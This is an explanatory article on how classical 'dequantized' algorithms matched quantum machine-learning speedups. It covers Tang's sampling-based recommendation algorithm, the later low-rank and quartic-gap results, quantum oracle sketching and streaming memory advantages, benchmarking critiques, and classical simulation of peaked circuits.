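A correct average is of little use if individual draws vary widely, so the variance matters more. It equals the average squared value minus the square of the average. The average squared value is the sum over all positions of pᵢ·(xᵢyᵢ/pᵢ)², which simplifies to xᵢ²yᵢ²/pᵢ. Since pᵢ is xᵢ²/‖x‖², each term equals ‖x‖²yᵢ², and the sum is ‖x‖²‖y‖². The average is the inner product x·y, so the variance is ‖x‖²‖y‖² − (x·y)². In the example it is 25·5 − 121 = 4, so a single draw is typically off by 2.

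The formula contains the vector lengths ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ but not n, the number of entries, so lists of a billion entries need no more draws than lists of two if ‖x‖, ‖y‖ and x·y are the same. This is because the computer often draws positions where x is large, and dividing by the probability makes each of those draws count for less.

Choosing positions uniformly doesn't have this property. In the example it would give values of 6 and 16, which also average 11 but have a variance of 25. If x and y each have a million entries, all 0 except for a 1 in the same position, the uniform method records a million about once in a million draws and 0 the rest of the time. Weighted sampling picks that position on the first draw and records exactly 1. Aaronson's earlier argument against the quantum clustering algorithm used uniform draws, so it applied only to lists with entries of similar size, a restriction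 that the tree removes.

Averaging N draws divides the typical error by √N, so an error of ε‖x‖‖y‖ takes on the order of 1/ε² draws. Tang averages the draws in groups of 9/(2ε²), which is 45,000 for a 1% error. Each group's average has at most a 2 in 9 chance of exceeding the allowed error. The algorithm then takes the median of the group averages, which exceeds the allowed error only if at least half of the averages do. About 83 groups reduce the chance of failure to one in a million.

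The error is relative to the lengths of the lists, not to their inner product, which can be a problem when the lists are nearly perpendicular. *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* (Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) calculates that an error of ε relative to the inner product takes (1/cos²θ − 1)/ε² draws, where θ is the angle between the lists. For (3, 4) and (1, 2), which point in nearly the same direction, about 330 draws give an accuracy of 1%. For two random lists of n numbers, 1/cos²θ is typically around n, so sampling loses its advantage. The recommendation algorithm mostly avoids this problem because it only needs the patterns that make up a substantial part of a user's row, and a poor estimate of a tiny part does little harm.

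Random choice is essential to this. When a reader of the blog raised the point, Aaronson gave a simpler example. Suppose a string of n bits is guaranteed to be either at least two-thirds ones or at most one-third ones. A few random samples are enough to tell which, as in a poll, but an algorithm without randomness has to read a number of bits proportional to n.

### Drawing the recommendation

Ben's row was not in the sample, but steps 1 to 3 describe it well, as 6 units of the pattern (½, ½, ½, ½) plus 4 units of (½, ½, −½, −½). The shop wants to draw a film with probability proportional to the square of its entry in the combined list, without writing out the list. Sampling from each pattern separately isn't enough, because the patterns reinforce each other for romantic comedies (3 + 2 = 5) and partly cancel for action films (3 − 2 = 1). This kind of cancellation seems to need a quantum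 computer.

Tang handles it with rejection sampling, an old technique in which a computer draws from a convenient distribution and discards some of the results. It works as follows for k patterns:

1. Pick a pattern at random, with probability proportional to the square of its amount (36 to 16 for Ben), and draw a film from that pattern.
2. Work out what every pattern contributes to that one film. Divide the square of the sum of these contributions by k times the sum of their squares.
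3. Accept the film with the resulting probability. Otherwise start again.

In Ben's case, step 1 proposes all four films equally often. For a romantic comedy, the contributions are 3 and 2, so the acceptance probability is 25/(2·13), or 96%. For an action film, they are 3 and −2, so the probability is 1/26, or 4%. Accepted films are therefore romantic comedies 25 times as often as action films, which matches the ratio of the squares of 5 and 1. Half of all proposals are accepted, so Ben's recommendation takes two attempts on average.

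The acceptance probability can never exceed one, because the square of a sum of k numbers is at most k times the sum of their squares. The computer also never has to calculate the length of the combined list, which would take a lot of computation. But the method is fast only if the pieces don't cancel too much. The average number of attempts is k times a factor C, which is the total squared length of the separate pieces divided by the squared length of their sum. For perpendicular patterns like Ben's, C is 1. If the pieces nearly cancel everywhere, C can be arbitrarily large, and the computer may take a very long time to accept a sample. In the recommendation algorithm, the patterns are close to perpendicular, and Tang could prove that C stays small.

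If Ben has rated only some of the films, those scores are still enough to estimate how much of each pattern he has, and the patterns can then be used to predict his missing scores.

### What the proof guarantees

Tang proved that the algorithm draws products with nearly the same probabilities as a measurement of the user's row in a low-rank approximation of the table. The running time depends on the number of patterns, the allowed error ε and how much of the user's row survives the approximation. The numbers of users and products affect it only through the trees, as a power of their logarithms. The classical algorithm makes errors in the approximation and in the final draw that the quantum one doesn't, but they are small enough that the bound on bad recommendations stays the same up to a constant factor.

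The guarantee for individual users covers a constant fraction of those Tang calls typical, who like roughly the average number of products. Tang describes a shop where a few customers like everything and the rest like only four products each. An approximation of that shop's table could be very accurate overall and still contain no useful information about most customers.

The algorithm's weakness is its large exponents. It discards patterns below a threshold σ, and R is ‖A‖/σ. At most R² patterns can lie above the threshold, so R = 10 allows up to 100. The table gives the bounds for R = 10 and an error of 10%, leaving out constants and logarithms. In the last row, r is the largest singular value divided by σ.

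| Version of the algorithm | Bound on the time | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | the larger of R³³/ε¹⁸ and R²⁴/ε²⁴ | 10⁵¹ |
| 2019 revision | R²⁴/ε¹² | 10³⁶ |
| 2023 thesis | R⁴r⁷/ε² | 10⁶ to 10¹³ |

Kerenidis and Prakash's imagined shop has 10¹⁴ possible scores, so reading the entire table would be 10³⁷ times faster than the July 2018 bound. With the same figures, the first version of the proof requires a sample of more than 10²⁵ rows from a table of only 100 million. The bound is an upper limit from a conservative proof, and Aaronson expected the algorithm to run much faster in practice than anyone could guarantee. In the comments under his post, Tang guessed that a more direct method could at least halve the exponents.

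The thesis, which draws on work with several co-authors, went much further. For 100 equally strong patterns, r is 1 and the bound is a million steps, while a single dominant pattern raises the bound to about 10¹³. The best quantum algorithm in Tang's comparison takes about R steps, here 10, to produce its output state. It also has the advantage that its time hardly depends on ε, although estimating a number from the output state takes more repeated runs for a smaller error. The remaining gap between R and R⁴ is a fourth-power speedup, and *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (2026) shows that this gap is tight.

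### Why the baseline had been missing

The classical algorithm could have appeared years before the quantum one. Arrazola and colleagues point out that only steps 3 and 4 were new in 2018. Frieze, Kannan and Vempala had already shown how to compute a description of the strong patterns in a time that didn't depend on the size of the table. They proposed calculating the result directly from that description, which takes about k·n steps for k patterns and n products. That is very fast on a real computer, and Arrazola and colleagues think sampling becomes preferable only for extremely large tables, so there had been little practical reason to look for a better method.

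Researchers on recommendation systems had come close as well. Tang traces the model to work from 1998 and identifies the closest earlier work as *Competitive Recommendation Systems*, a 2002 paper by Petros Drineas, Prabhakar Raghavan and Iordanis Kerenidis, who later helped design the quantum algorithm. Its introduction suggests finding good recommendations by sampling, without reading all the data. But the paper mainly aimed to use as few ratings as possible, and attempts to carry out the suggestion failed because they still involved writing out lists with one entry per product. Tang calls the story "quite odd", since the missing step seems much easier than the part people already knew.

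The classical systems in the 2016 comparison had a harder task than the quantum algorithm, because they reconstructed whole rows instead of sampling one product. Researchers also assumed that the classical systems received the data as a plain list, in which even finding a nonzero entry can take linear time, while the quantum algorithm started with the tree already built. Nobody had yet asked how fast a classical computer could be if it had the same tree and only had to sample one product.

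That question arose only because of a quantum algorithm. A measurement returns only one position, so Kerenidis and Prakash had to show that a single sample was enough for a useful recommendation and specify how the data would be stored. For this reason, Aaronson called the result both a defeat and a victory for research on quantum algorithms.

Tang's own claim also needed adjusting. The July 2018 abstract presents the new algorithm as an exponential improvement on earlier classical ones, but those had worked without the tree and had mostly tried to reconstruct whole rows. In the April 2019 revision, Tang puts the comparison with the quantum algorithm first and claims an exponential improvement over earlier classical systems only "under strong input assumptions".

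## 2018 to 2026: what was left of the speedup

By November 2018 Tang had also found a classical counterpart to quantum principal component analysis, which extracts the strongest patterns from a dataset. Tang, András Gilyén and Seth Lloyd had written a classical algorithm for regression, which fits a formula to data by solving a linear system. Lloyd had helped invent both HHL and quantum principal component analysis, so he was now developing classical counterparts to his own quantum algorithms. Like the recommendation algorithm, the new ones require data that are close to low rank and assume sampling and query access.

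### One framework for low-rank problems

A quantum technique called singular value transformation covers most of these tasks. It applies a chosen function to every singular value of a matrix. Replacing each singular value with its reciprocal solves a linear system, and setting the small ones to zero produces recommendations. In 2020 Nai-Hui Chia, Gilyén, Tang and colleagues published a classical version for matrices close to low rank, though they corrected its result for regression in 2023. Their algorithms need sampling and query access to the data, and the approximate answers they produce can be sampled and queried in the same way, so the output of one can be the input to the next.

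A query is one use of that access, such as looking up an entry or drawing a position. According to *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, the number of queries these classical algorithms make is polynomial in the condition number, the normalized Frobenius norm ρ, and 1/ε, where ε is the error. It doesn't directly depend on the size of the matrix.

The ratio ρ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, divided by the largest singular value. The squared singular values have the same sum as the squared entries, so ρ is larger when a matrix has many strong patterns. The table of four users and four films has singular values of 12 and 8, which gives ρ = √208/12, or 1.2. A hundred equally strong patterns give ρ = 10, and a million give ρ = 1,000. The quantum algorithms have no exponential speedup when ρ, the condition number and 1/ε are all at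 most polylogarithmic in the size of the matrix.

Dequantization was still spreading in September 2026, when *A Quantum-Inspired Dequantization Method for Diagonally Weighted Matrix Functions* (Isogai, Murao and Yamasaki, 2026) presented a classical algorithm that matched a quantum algorithm for choosing random features. Random-feature methods approximate a complicated function by a sum of randomly chosen waves, and the quantum algorithm picks waves that suit the data. It had seemed safe from dequantization because it inverts a matrix that is a product of several factors, and classical methods then needed sampling access to the product. The new algorithm samples only from the factor that holds the probabilities of the data points. At most 10,000 points can have a probability of 1/10,000 or more, so the algorithm finds those points, calculates with the small matrix for them, and ignores the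 rest.

The time bound for the classical algorithm of Isogai and colleagues grows with the 18th power of one parameter and the sixth power of the inverse error. The quantum algorithm's time grows only linearly with that parameter. If the parameter and the inverse error are both 10, the classical bound is 10²⁴ steps. The claim of a superpolynomial speedup no longer holds, but the classical algorithm would be too slow to use if it really took as long as the bound allows.

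### Systems outside its reach

The framework doesn't help with the sparse, high-rank systems HHL was designed for. An invertible matrix with N rows has N nonzero singular values, each at least as large as the largest one divided by the condition number κ, so ρ is at least √N/κ. With a million equations and a condition number of 2, ρ is at least 500, and a classical algorithm that makes ρ⁴ queries would make more than 60 billion. Reading every nonzero entry of a matrix with ten per row would take only ten million. HHL's running time on a sparse matrix doesn't depend on ρ.

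Allan Grønlund and Kasper Green Larsen proved the exponential gap for some sparse systems whose condition number grows like the logarithm of their size, even when the classical algorithm has sampling and query access. Shouvanik Chakrabarti and three colleagues at JPMorganChase, who wrote the paper on the quartic gap, give another example with a condition number of at most 6. Its solution contains the Fourier transform of N hidden signs. A quantum computer can sample from the solution after a single query, while a classical computer needs on the order of N/log N queries. Both groups constructed their systems for the proof, so Aaronson's complaint that such systems are artificial still applies.

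### When the classical side gets too much

Sampling and query access lets a classical algorithm look up an entry exactly, which a quantum algorithm can't do if it receives only copies of a state. *Revisiting dequantization and quantum advantage in learning tasks* (Cotler, Huang and McClean, 2021) showed how large the difference can be.

Suppose two lists each contain a million numbers. Every number in the first list is 1/1,000, so the squares add up to one. The second list is identical except that its first number is −1/1,000. A classical computer with query access can tell which list is which by reading the first number of either one.

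The task is much harder for a quantum computer that receives the lists as states. Measuring positions doesn't help, because the squared entries are all the same. No other measurement of a few copies can reliably distinguish the two states either, because their inner product is 1 − 2/1,000,000, which is very close to one. By the standard formula for distinguishing quantum states, the computer needs about 130,000 copies of each to be right 90% of the time, and that number grows in proportion to the length of the lists.

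This can also happen when the lists are far apart. In a second example, Cotler and colleagues compare a random list of real numbers with random lists of complex numbers. The classical computer again needs only one lookup in each list, while the quantum computer needs a number of copies that grows at least as fast as the square root of the list's length.

The objection is strongest for states produced by an experiment or a quantum circuit, because there is no stored list to look up values in. Cotler and colleagues show that providing sampling and query access to the output of a quantum circuit is at least as hard as a class of counting problems that computer scientists consider intractable. They suggest giving the classical algorithm the results of measurements on the states instead. Under that comparison, quantum principal component analysis regains its exponential advantage, as Huang, Cotler,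 McClean and others had proved that year.

However, Cotler and colleagues concede that the original comparison is reasonable when the states encode classical data already in memory. In this case, preparing either kind of access takes time proportional to the length of the list; sampling and query access is the less demanding of the two, and the dequantized algorithms leave no exponential speedup. Kerenidis and Prakash's shop, with its tree of ratings, is one example. A quantum computer connected to such a tree could also look up the first number, so the minus sign would not be a problem.

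### A fourth-power gap

The remaining question is how large the polynomial speedup is when both computers have the same stored data. Chakrabarti and colleagues answered much of it in October 2026. They counted queries for a fixed condition number and error, and gave the quantum computer the same operations as the classical one, but in superposition.

Quantum algorithms for dense linear systems need about ρ queries, while the classical regression algorithm that Gilyén, Zhao Song and Tang published in 2022 needs about ρ⁶. From 2023 on, three groups reduced the classical count to about ρ⁴: Changpeng Shao and Ashley Montanaro, Ainesh Bakshi and Tang, and Tyler Chen and colleagues. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

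| Algorithm | Queries | Queries at ρ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, 2022 | ρ⁶ | 1 trillion |
| Classical, from 2023 | ρ⁴ | 100 million |
| Quantum | ρ | 100 |

Better classical algorithms cut the speedup at ρ = 100 from ten billion to one million. If they had reached ρ², the speedup would have dropped to 100. Chakrabarti and colleagues proved that this can't happen in general, because for some matrices every classical algorithm with sampling and query access needs on the order of ρ⁴/log ρ queries. Earlier lower bounds for well-conditioned linear systems were no higher than ρ².

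The matrices in the proof have entries of known size, but many of the signs are hidden. Lengths and sampling probabilities depend only on the squares of the entries, so sampling gives the classical algorithm no extra information. Each query reveals at most one sign. The equations are arranged so that much of the solution consists of sums over all the hidden signs, with a different pattern of pluses and minuses for each sum. To sample from the solution correctly, an algorithm must favor the positions where these sums are large and positive, and knowing a small share of the signs hardly helps.

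For ρ = 100, such a matrix has on the order of 10⁸ hidden signs. Up to a logarithmic factor, the best classical algorithm does no better than reading the whole matrix. A quantum computer can apply all the signs in superposition with one query, and needs about ρ repetitions to amplify the part of the state that holds the solution.

OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol found the main theorem. Its first proofs were hard to follow even for experts, so Chakrabarti and colleagues spent much of their effort rewriting them and then verified the results independently. Aaronson had hoped in 2017 for an exponential lower bound, but the one the model found in 2026, for related problems, is a fourth power.

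A fourth-power speedup may still be useful, even though error-corrected quantum computers will be far slower per operation than ordinary ones. Suppose a quantum query takes a million times as long as a classical one. If the classical algorithm needed only ρ² queries, the two algorithms would take equally long at ρ = one million. Since ρ² can't exceed the rank, the matrix would need at least 10¹² rows. If the classical algorithm needs ρ⁴ queries, they take equally long at ρ = 100, for which 10,000 rows can be enough. At ρ = 10,000, the classical algorithm would take about four months at a billion queries a second, and the quantum one would take ten seconds.

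Using projections of future hardware, Ryan Babbush and colleagues in 2021 and Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer in 2023 also concluded that quadratic speedups are unlikely to give a practical advantage on early error-corrected machines. Babbush and colleagues found fourth-power speedups considerably more promising. But a matrix with ρ = 10,000 has at least 10⁸ rows, and if it is dense, the quantum computer needs a QRAM with 10¹⁶ entries. The comparison doesn't include the resources needed to build or fill that memory.

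The theorem also covers only the worst case and small errors. For one family with a condition number of at most 10.5, it applies to errors below about 1.2%. It is about sampling from a solution, and estimating a single number can be much easier. For example, in another of the families, the largest eigenvalue is known to within 0.01 without any queries. The theorem doesn't cover low-rank approximations whose error is measured relative to the whole table. Tang's recommendations rely on this looser kind of guarantee.

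### Saving memory instead of time

Huang and McClean returned to stored data in April 2026, with Haimeng Zhao and four others. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, has a proved exponential advantage in memory and needs no QRAM. The quantum computer receives the data one item at a time, uses each item once and discards it.

Suppose an algorithm has to flip the sign of every amplitude, out of N, whose position has a certain property. Amplitudes are complex numbers, so flipping the sign of one means rotating it by 180 degrees. Each data item gives a random position and records whether the property holds there. If it does, the computer rotates the amplitude at that position by 180·N/M degrees, where M is the total number of items it will read.

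With four positions and 400 items, each rotation is 1.8 degrees. Each position comes up about 100 times, so a "yes" amplitude is rotated by about 180 degrees in total, while a "no" amplitude stays where it was. The counts vary by chance, and the amplitude of a "yes" position that comes up only 90 times is rotated by 162 degrees. Reading more items and rotating by less each time reduces this error, which shrinks like N/M. For general random operations, it would shrink only like N²/M, and the computer would have to read too many items to have any advantage. The error is smaller here because each rotation acts on only one position.

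One such round replaces one query to a QRAM. An algorithm that makes Q queries needs each of them to be Q times as accurate, so it reads about N·Q²/ε items in total. With a million positions (N), ten queries (Q) and an error of 1% (ε), that is ten billion items. Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* explains that the square arises because probabilities are squares of amplitudes. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can achieve slower growth. To get results out, they measure the final states in a way that produces a small classical model that can classify new items on an ordinary computer.

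The proof that classical computers need more memory uses data that arrive in pieces. Each hidden bit is determined by two random strings together, and neither string alone reveals anything about it. The items come in blocks of about N, and each block contains only first strings or only second strings. A classical computer with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block to the next. M items have about M/N boundaries between blocks, so the computer can collect at most about S·M/N useful bits. If a classical algorithm needs C queries to solve the problem, S·M/N must be at least C. For a fixed error, the quantum computer reads N·Q² items, so a classical computer that reads the same number needs S ≥ C/Q².

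A gap in queries therefore gives an advantage in memory only when it is larger than quadratic. The extreme case is a generalization of Aaronson and Ambainis's Fourier transform problem, for which Q is constant and C is nearly N. A classical computer then needs nearly N bits, while the quantum computer needs a polylogarithmic number of qubits.

Linear systems can encode such problems because they can encode any quantum program. Zhao and colleagues proved that a quantum computer of polylogarithmic size can solve a suitable sparse system of N equations from a stream of data in about N steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also proved that a classical computer needs exponentially more memory to do the same. The proof uses data that keep changing while the answer stays the same. In that setting, a classical computer with too little memory also needs superpolynomially more data and time.

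There is no such speedup over a computer with enough memory. A classical machine with room for about N numbers can store everything and finish in comparable time, perhaps sooner, since its operations are faster. For data that don't change, the evidence that small classical machines must be slow is that the best known algorithms are slow on them.

Chakrabarti and colleagues applied the same kind of argument to their own dense systems, where Q is about √N and C about N². With about N³ items, a quantum computer needs on the order of log N qubits, while a classical one needs nearly N bits. They also tested how much this difference depends on how the data arrive. If both strings for a sign arrive together, a classical computer can also succeed with on the order of log N bits and no more than about N³ items. If the strings arrive separately, on the order of log N bits are still enough if the classical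 computer can read about N⁵ items.

### Film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much memory quantum oracle sketching would save on real data, including film reviews and measurements of gene activity in individual blood cells. The tasks were to sort items into two categories and to find the strongest pattern in the data. They compared it with several classical streaming methods, classical methods that store the data as a sparse matrix, and quantum algorithms with a QRAM. Each method could use as much data and time as it needed. For the same quality of results, quantum oracle sketching needed fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits, which is 10,000 to a million times less memory than the other methods needed.

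But nobody ran the quantum algorithm on these datasets, even in simulation. The circuits are too deep to simulate at that size, so Zhao and colleagues predicted the results from the algorithm's mathematical guarantees. They simulated only the loading step, on random examples. They count one qubit and one stored number as the same amount of memory, so a million times the memory of 60 qubits is 60 million numbers. At eight bytes each, those numbers take up about half a gigabyte, which fits on a phone. Zhao and colleagues expect the advantage to matter for much larger datasets, where a few hundred qubits might outperform very large classical machines.

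The classical baselines were general-purpose methods with proven guarantees, and Zhao and colleagues left comparisons with methods tailored to each dataset for later. Film reviews don't arrive as pairs of random strings in separate blocks, so the theorem doesn't exclude a classical method that sorts them well with little memory. Zhao and colleagues reply, correctly, that any classical method that works on all inputs must also handle the hard ones, but a method for sorting film reviews only has to work on film reviews.

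### Running it on a machine

*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, September 2026) examines what the method would require of real hardware. The quantum state has to survive until the whole data stream has passed, and the machine has to accept new data in the middle of a computation. But current quantum computers mostly run complete circuits that users submit in advance.

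Markidis therefore tried an offline version, in which an ordinary computer first reads the data and compiles all the rotations into a fixed circuit. The quantum computer then performs the same operations as before. But the ordinary computer has to build and store the circuit, so the proved memory advantage no longer applies.

The test data were 32 artificial DNA sequences, mutated copies of four originals, and the task was to match each sequence with a relative. The sequences contain 16,288 short fragments. In a calculation that assumed perfect hardware, sampling about half that number was enough for 99% accuracy. The similarity scores still contained errors at that point, so a task like this one can tolerate fairly imprecise data loading.

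The circuits were much less practical. In a smaller test with eight shorter sequences and nine qubits, 1,024 samples took about a million two-qubit operations, or roughly 1,000 per sample. Combining the rotations on the same position reduced the total to 398,000, still far too many for current machines. Markidis compiled the circuits for a machine whose qubits can interact only with their neighbors, so a better-connected machine would probably need fewer operations.

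### Data in random order

Other researchers asked whether the memory advantage depends on the order the data arrive in. *Four Ways to Stream* (Voronova, 2026) describes a problem behind many earlier advantages of this kind. The stream first gives n hidden bits, then pairs of positions, each with a claim about whether the two bits there are equal. The computer must decide whether the claims are all right or all wrong. A classical computer has to remember about √n of the bits to have a good chance of checking a pair, while a quantum computer needs only about log n qubits. But if everything arrives in random order, a pair comes up early, and the classical computer can store it and wait for its two bits.

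In *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams*, Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026) note that the items in Zhao and colleagues' stream are neither independent nor in uniformly random order. In November 2026 they proved an exponential quantum memory advantage that holds when the items arrive in random order. Their stream assigns a random bit to every possible symbol at every position of a code, and the task is to find a codeword whose symbols all have the bit 1. ChatGPT 6 Astra provided the first sketch of the proof that classical computers need exponentially more memory for this task.

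Voronova constructed a different problem, in which quantum memory and random order together are exponentially more powerful than either alone. The computer has to answer questions while the data are still arriving, and the measurement that answers one question destroys the quantum state. When the data come in random order, enough arrive between questions to rebuild the state. Neither this problem nor the one that Bouland and colleagues solved is a machine learning task. Neither paper proves an exponential memory advantage for classification or linear systems when the data come in random order.

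## 2019 to 2026: how the claims were checked on data and in open challenges

The specialists in Berkeley had checked Tang's proof, but measuring the algorithm's speed and accuracy in practice required running it. Arrazola and colleagues, including Lloyd, did this in 2019 for the recommendation algorithm and the related one that solves linear systems. They worked at Xanadu, a company that builds quantum computers.

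### The classical replacements on a computer

Their largest test was a linear system with 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) unknowns. No computer could store a matrix that large, so they chose one whose entries follow a formula and calculated each entry when the algorithm needed it. The algorithm sampled only 150 rows and 150 columns.

| Rank and condition number | Average relative error of the solution | Running time |
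|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 4.3 hours |
| 5 | 1.24 | 8.6 hours |
| 10 | 4.14 | 29 hours |

An error of 0.41 means the entries of the solution were off by an average of 41% of their true value. When the rank and condition number were 10, the entries were off by about four times their true value, so the answer was useless.

Arrazola and colleagues concluded that the algorithms run much faster than the proofs guarantee. For rank and condition number 10, the proved bound gives about 10²² operations, which would take 300,000 years at a billion operations a second, while the actual run took 29 hours. This gap is less impressive than it looks, because the bound is for an error of at most 1 and the run's error was larger, although the two errors are defined differently. For rank and condition number 3, the same formula gives only about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations, or half a minute at that speed, and the actual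 run took longer, at 4.3 hours. Other tests suggested that the bound may be realistic in how time depends on error. It has the time growing with the sixth power of the inverse error, so halving the error would take 64 times as long.

On smaller matrices, they could compare the sampling algorithms with an ordinary calculation that uses the whole matrix.

| Data | Size | Rank | Condition number | Sampling | Ordinary calculation | Typical error of sampling |
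|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random matrix | 40,000 × 20,000 | 5 | 5 | 2,470 s | 5,193 s | 9% |
| S&P 500 share prices | 475 × 475 | 475 | 22,300 | 114 s | 0.15 s | 74% |
| MovieLens film ratings | 611 × 9,724 | 611 | 181 | 156 s | 2 s | 71% |

The sampling algorithm was faster only on the random matrix, which was designed to have a low rank and condition number. Even there, the gain came from the older half of the method, which finds the patterns in a small sample, as Frieze, Kannan and Vempala had proposed in 1998. This took 84 seconds, compared with 5,191 seconds for the full matrix. The two steps added in 2018 took about 900 seconds, while the ordinary calculation did the same work in less than two seconds. Most of the remaining time was spent preparing the sampling probabilities.

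The share prices came from a standard investment problem, reaching a target return with as little risk as possible. The film test was the kind of task the recommendation algorithm was meant for. In both tests, sampling was 78 to 760 times slower and much less accurate. Both datasets are far smaller than those the algorithm was designed for, so these results don't show how it would do on a table of 100 million users. But even for a shop with a million products, the ordinary calculation from the 1998 method's patterns would take only about a tenth of a second per recommendation.

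### A known technique in disguise

*Quantum-Inspired Algorithms from Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (Chepurko, Clarkson and colleagues, 2020) showed that the new algorithms were an indirect form of leverage-score sampling, a standard way of shrinking large matrices. A row's leverage score measures how much the row is needed to describe the patterns in the matrix, regardless of how strong those patterns are.

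Suppose 99 users like only romantic comedies, with the row (1, 0), and one user likes only action films, with the row (0, 1). All the rows have the same length, so sampling by squared length picks the action fan once in 100 draws. The leverage score is 1/99 for each romantic comedy fan and 1 for the action fan, since no other user likes action films. Sampling by leverage score therefore picks the action fan half the time.

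The two sets of probabilities differ by at most a factor of the square of the condition number, which is 99 in this example. An algorithm that samples by length can compensate by drawing that many times more rows. Researchers who followed Tang used this approach without mentioning leverage scores, and the extra sampling explains some of the large powers of the condition number in their algorithms' running times. The bound for the 2018 linear systems algorithm grew with the 16th power of the condition number. Chepurko and colleagues used existing results on leverage scores to reduce this to the third power for ridge regression, a version of the problem that penalizes large solutions.

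The exponents remained a problem for other tasks. *Fast and Practical Quantum-Inspired Classical Algorithms for Solving Linear Systems* (Zuo and Li, 2023) reported that the best general algorithms still had exponents of at least six, too high for practical use. Dequantization had removed the exponential speedup without giving shops a better way to recommend products.

### Quantum models against standard classifiers

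Meanwhile, many researchers worked on variational quantum models. These are quantum circuits with adjustable settings, which a classical computer tunes on examples, much as it would train a neural network. Few proofs exist about how well these models learn, so researchers usually simulate a small quantum computer, train the model on a small dataset, and compare its score with a classical model's.

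In *Better than classical?* (2024), Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld gave several reasons to distrust the published results. They found 55 relevant papers on quantum machine learning with a form of "outperform" in the title or abstract. About 40% claimed that a quantum model beat a classical one, and about half claimed to improve on an earlier quantum method. Only three reported that a quantum model had failed to beat a classical one.

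Honest researchers can produce such a record if they publish only their best results. Bowles and colleagues simulated 100 researchers who each try 20 quantum models and publish the best one. The quantum models have a true average score of 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the classical models average 0.65. The best of 20 draws is typically almost two standard deviations above the average, so the published quantum scores average 0.74. The researchers don't select their classical models this way, so the quantum models appear to be better by 0.09 when they are actually worse on average.

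The datasets were another problem. Many papers use MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, but a simulated quantum computer can handle only a few dozen numbers, so researchers shrink the images first. At four by four pixels, 70% of the test images also appear in the training set, so a model can memorize them. Of the 15 MNIST papers that Bowles and colleagues examined, only four used all ten digits. The others separated two digits, which can be very easy. For example, a classifier that draws a single straight boundary can tell zeros from ones almost perfectly.

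Bowles and colleagues chose 12 influential quantum models through a partly random procedure and tested them on 160 datasets from six kinds of classification task. They compared them with standard classical models, such as small neural networks and support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap. They searched extensively for good hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training. The classical models did better overall. Almost all the quantum models did particularly badly on what should have been the easiest task, where a straight boundary separates the classes.

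They also ran an ablation, which removes one component of a method to see how much it contributes. They removed entanglement, a link between qubits that makes it impossible to describe each one separately. Without it, a classical computer can efficiently simulate even large circuits of this kind. Most of the models showed no significant drop in performance, and some did better, so their performance mostly did not depend on the feature that makes them hard to simulate. Models that combined quantum and classical parts performed about as well as their purely classical versions.

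The largest simulated circuit had 18 qubits, so the study can't show how such models would perform on a large, error-free quantum computer. It does undermine other researchers' use of small experiments as evidence of an advantage. Bowles and colleagues worked at Xanadu, a quantum computing company with no commercial reason to want this result.

### Peaked circuits

Outside machine learning, companies were claiming that their quantum computers had outperformed classical ones. In 2019, Google's 53-qubit processor took 200 seconds to sample from the output of a random circuit, a task that Google estimated would take a classical computer 10,000 years. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* that this estimate was for one particular algorithm. Other researchers soon estimated two and a half days on a supercomputer,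 and later programs needed hours and then minutes. No classical computer could check the output of these experiments at full scale, which is also a weakness that Lanes and colleagues object to.

Aaronson and Yuxuan Zhang proposed peaked circuits in 2024 as a way around this. A peaked circuit looks random but returns one string of bits far more often than any other. The circuit's builder knows the string and can check an answer immediately, while everyone else has to run or simulate the circuit to find it.

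In *Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits*, Gharibyan, Mullath and colleagues (2025), most of them at the startup BlueQubit, built such circuits for 56 qubits. They began with a short circuit that had a peak and inserted a long block of operations followed by the same operations in reverse. The two halves cancel, so the peak survives. To hide the cancellation, they changed the settings of the operations, replaced some groups of operations with equivalents, and swapped qubits throughout the circuit. They ran a circuit with 1,917 two-qubit operations on a Quantinuum computer, and 17 of 2,000 measurements gave the hidden string. Random measurements would almost never give the same string twice, because there are about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible 56-bit strings.

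Late in 2025, IBM and other organizations launched the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public website where anyone can submit quantum or classical results for the same problems. BlueQubit submitted its circuits there, and IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker* describes what happened next.

| Date | Quantum computers | Classical computers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about two hours on Quantinuum's machine | 3.2 million years, by extrapolation |
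| November 2025 | runs with about 4,000 two-qubit operations on an IBM machine begin to pull ahead | within days, a new method from IBM researchers is faster |
| December 2025 | under 12 minutes for 5,000 operations on an IBM machine | almost four months, by estimate |
| February 2026 | no new runs reported | between an hour and a few seconds |

Kremer and Dupuis (2026), both at IBM, describe one of the successful classical methods in *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits*. They started in the middle of the circuit, where the second half begins to undo the first, and worked outward in both directions. At each step they combined the operations from both sides into one compressed table. Most of the operations cancel, so the table stays small.

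Gharibyan and colleagues had tried the same attack and failed because the swapped qubits made the table grow too large. Kremer and Dupuis added a step they call unswapping. Whenever the table becomes too large, the program tries exchanging neighboring qubits and keeps every exchange that shrinks the table. It then relabels the rest of the circuit to match and continues. They solved the circuit with 1,917 operations in 4,059 seconds on a single graphics processor (GPU), about half the time of the quantum run. The hidden string appeared in about 110 of 1,000 samples, a much cleaner output than the quantum run's.

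Unswapping doesn't work on circuits without such a mirrored block, and Kremer and Dupuis leave open whether peaked circuits can be built that resist every classical attack. But the cancellation that made BlueQubit's circuits checkable also made them easy to simulate, so hiding the cancellation better might only slow the attack down.

### Why 3.2 million years was not a lower bound

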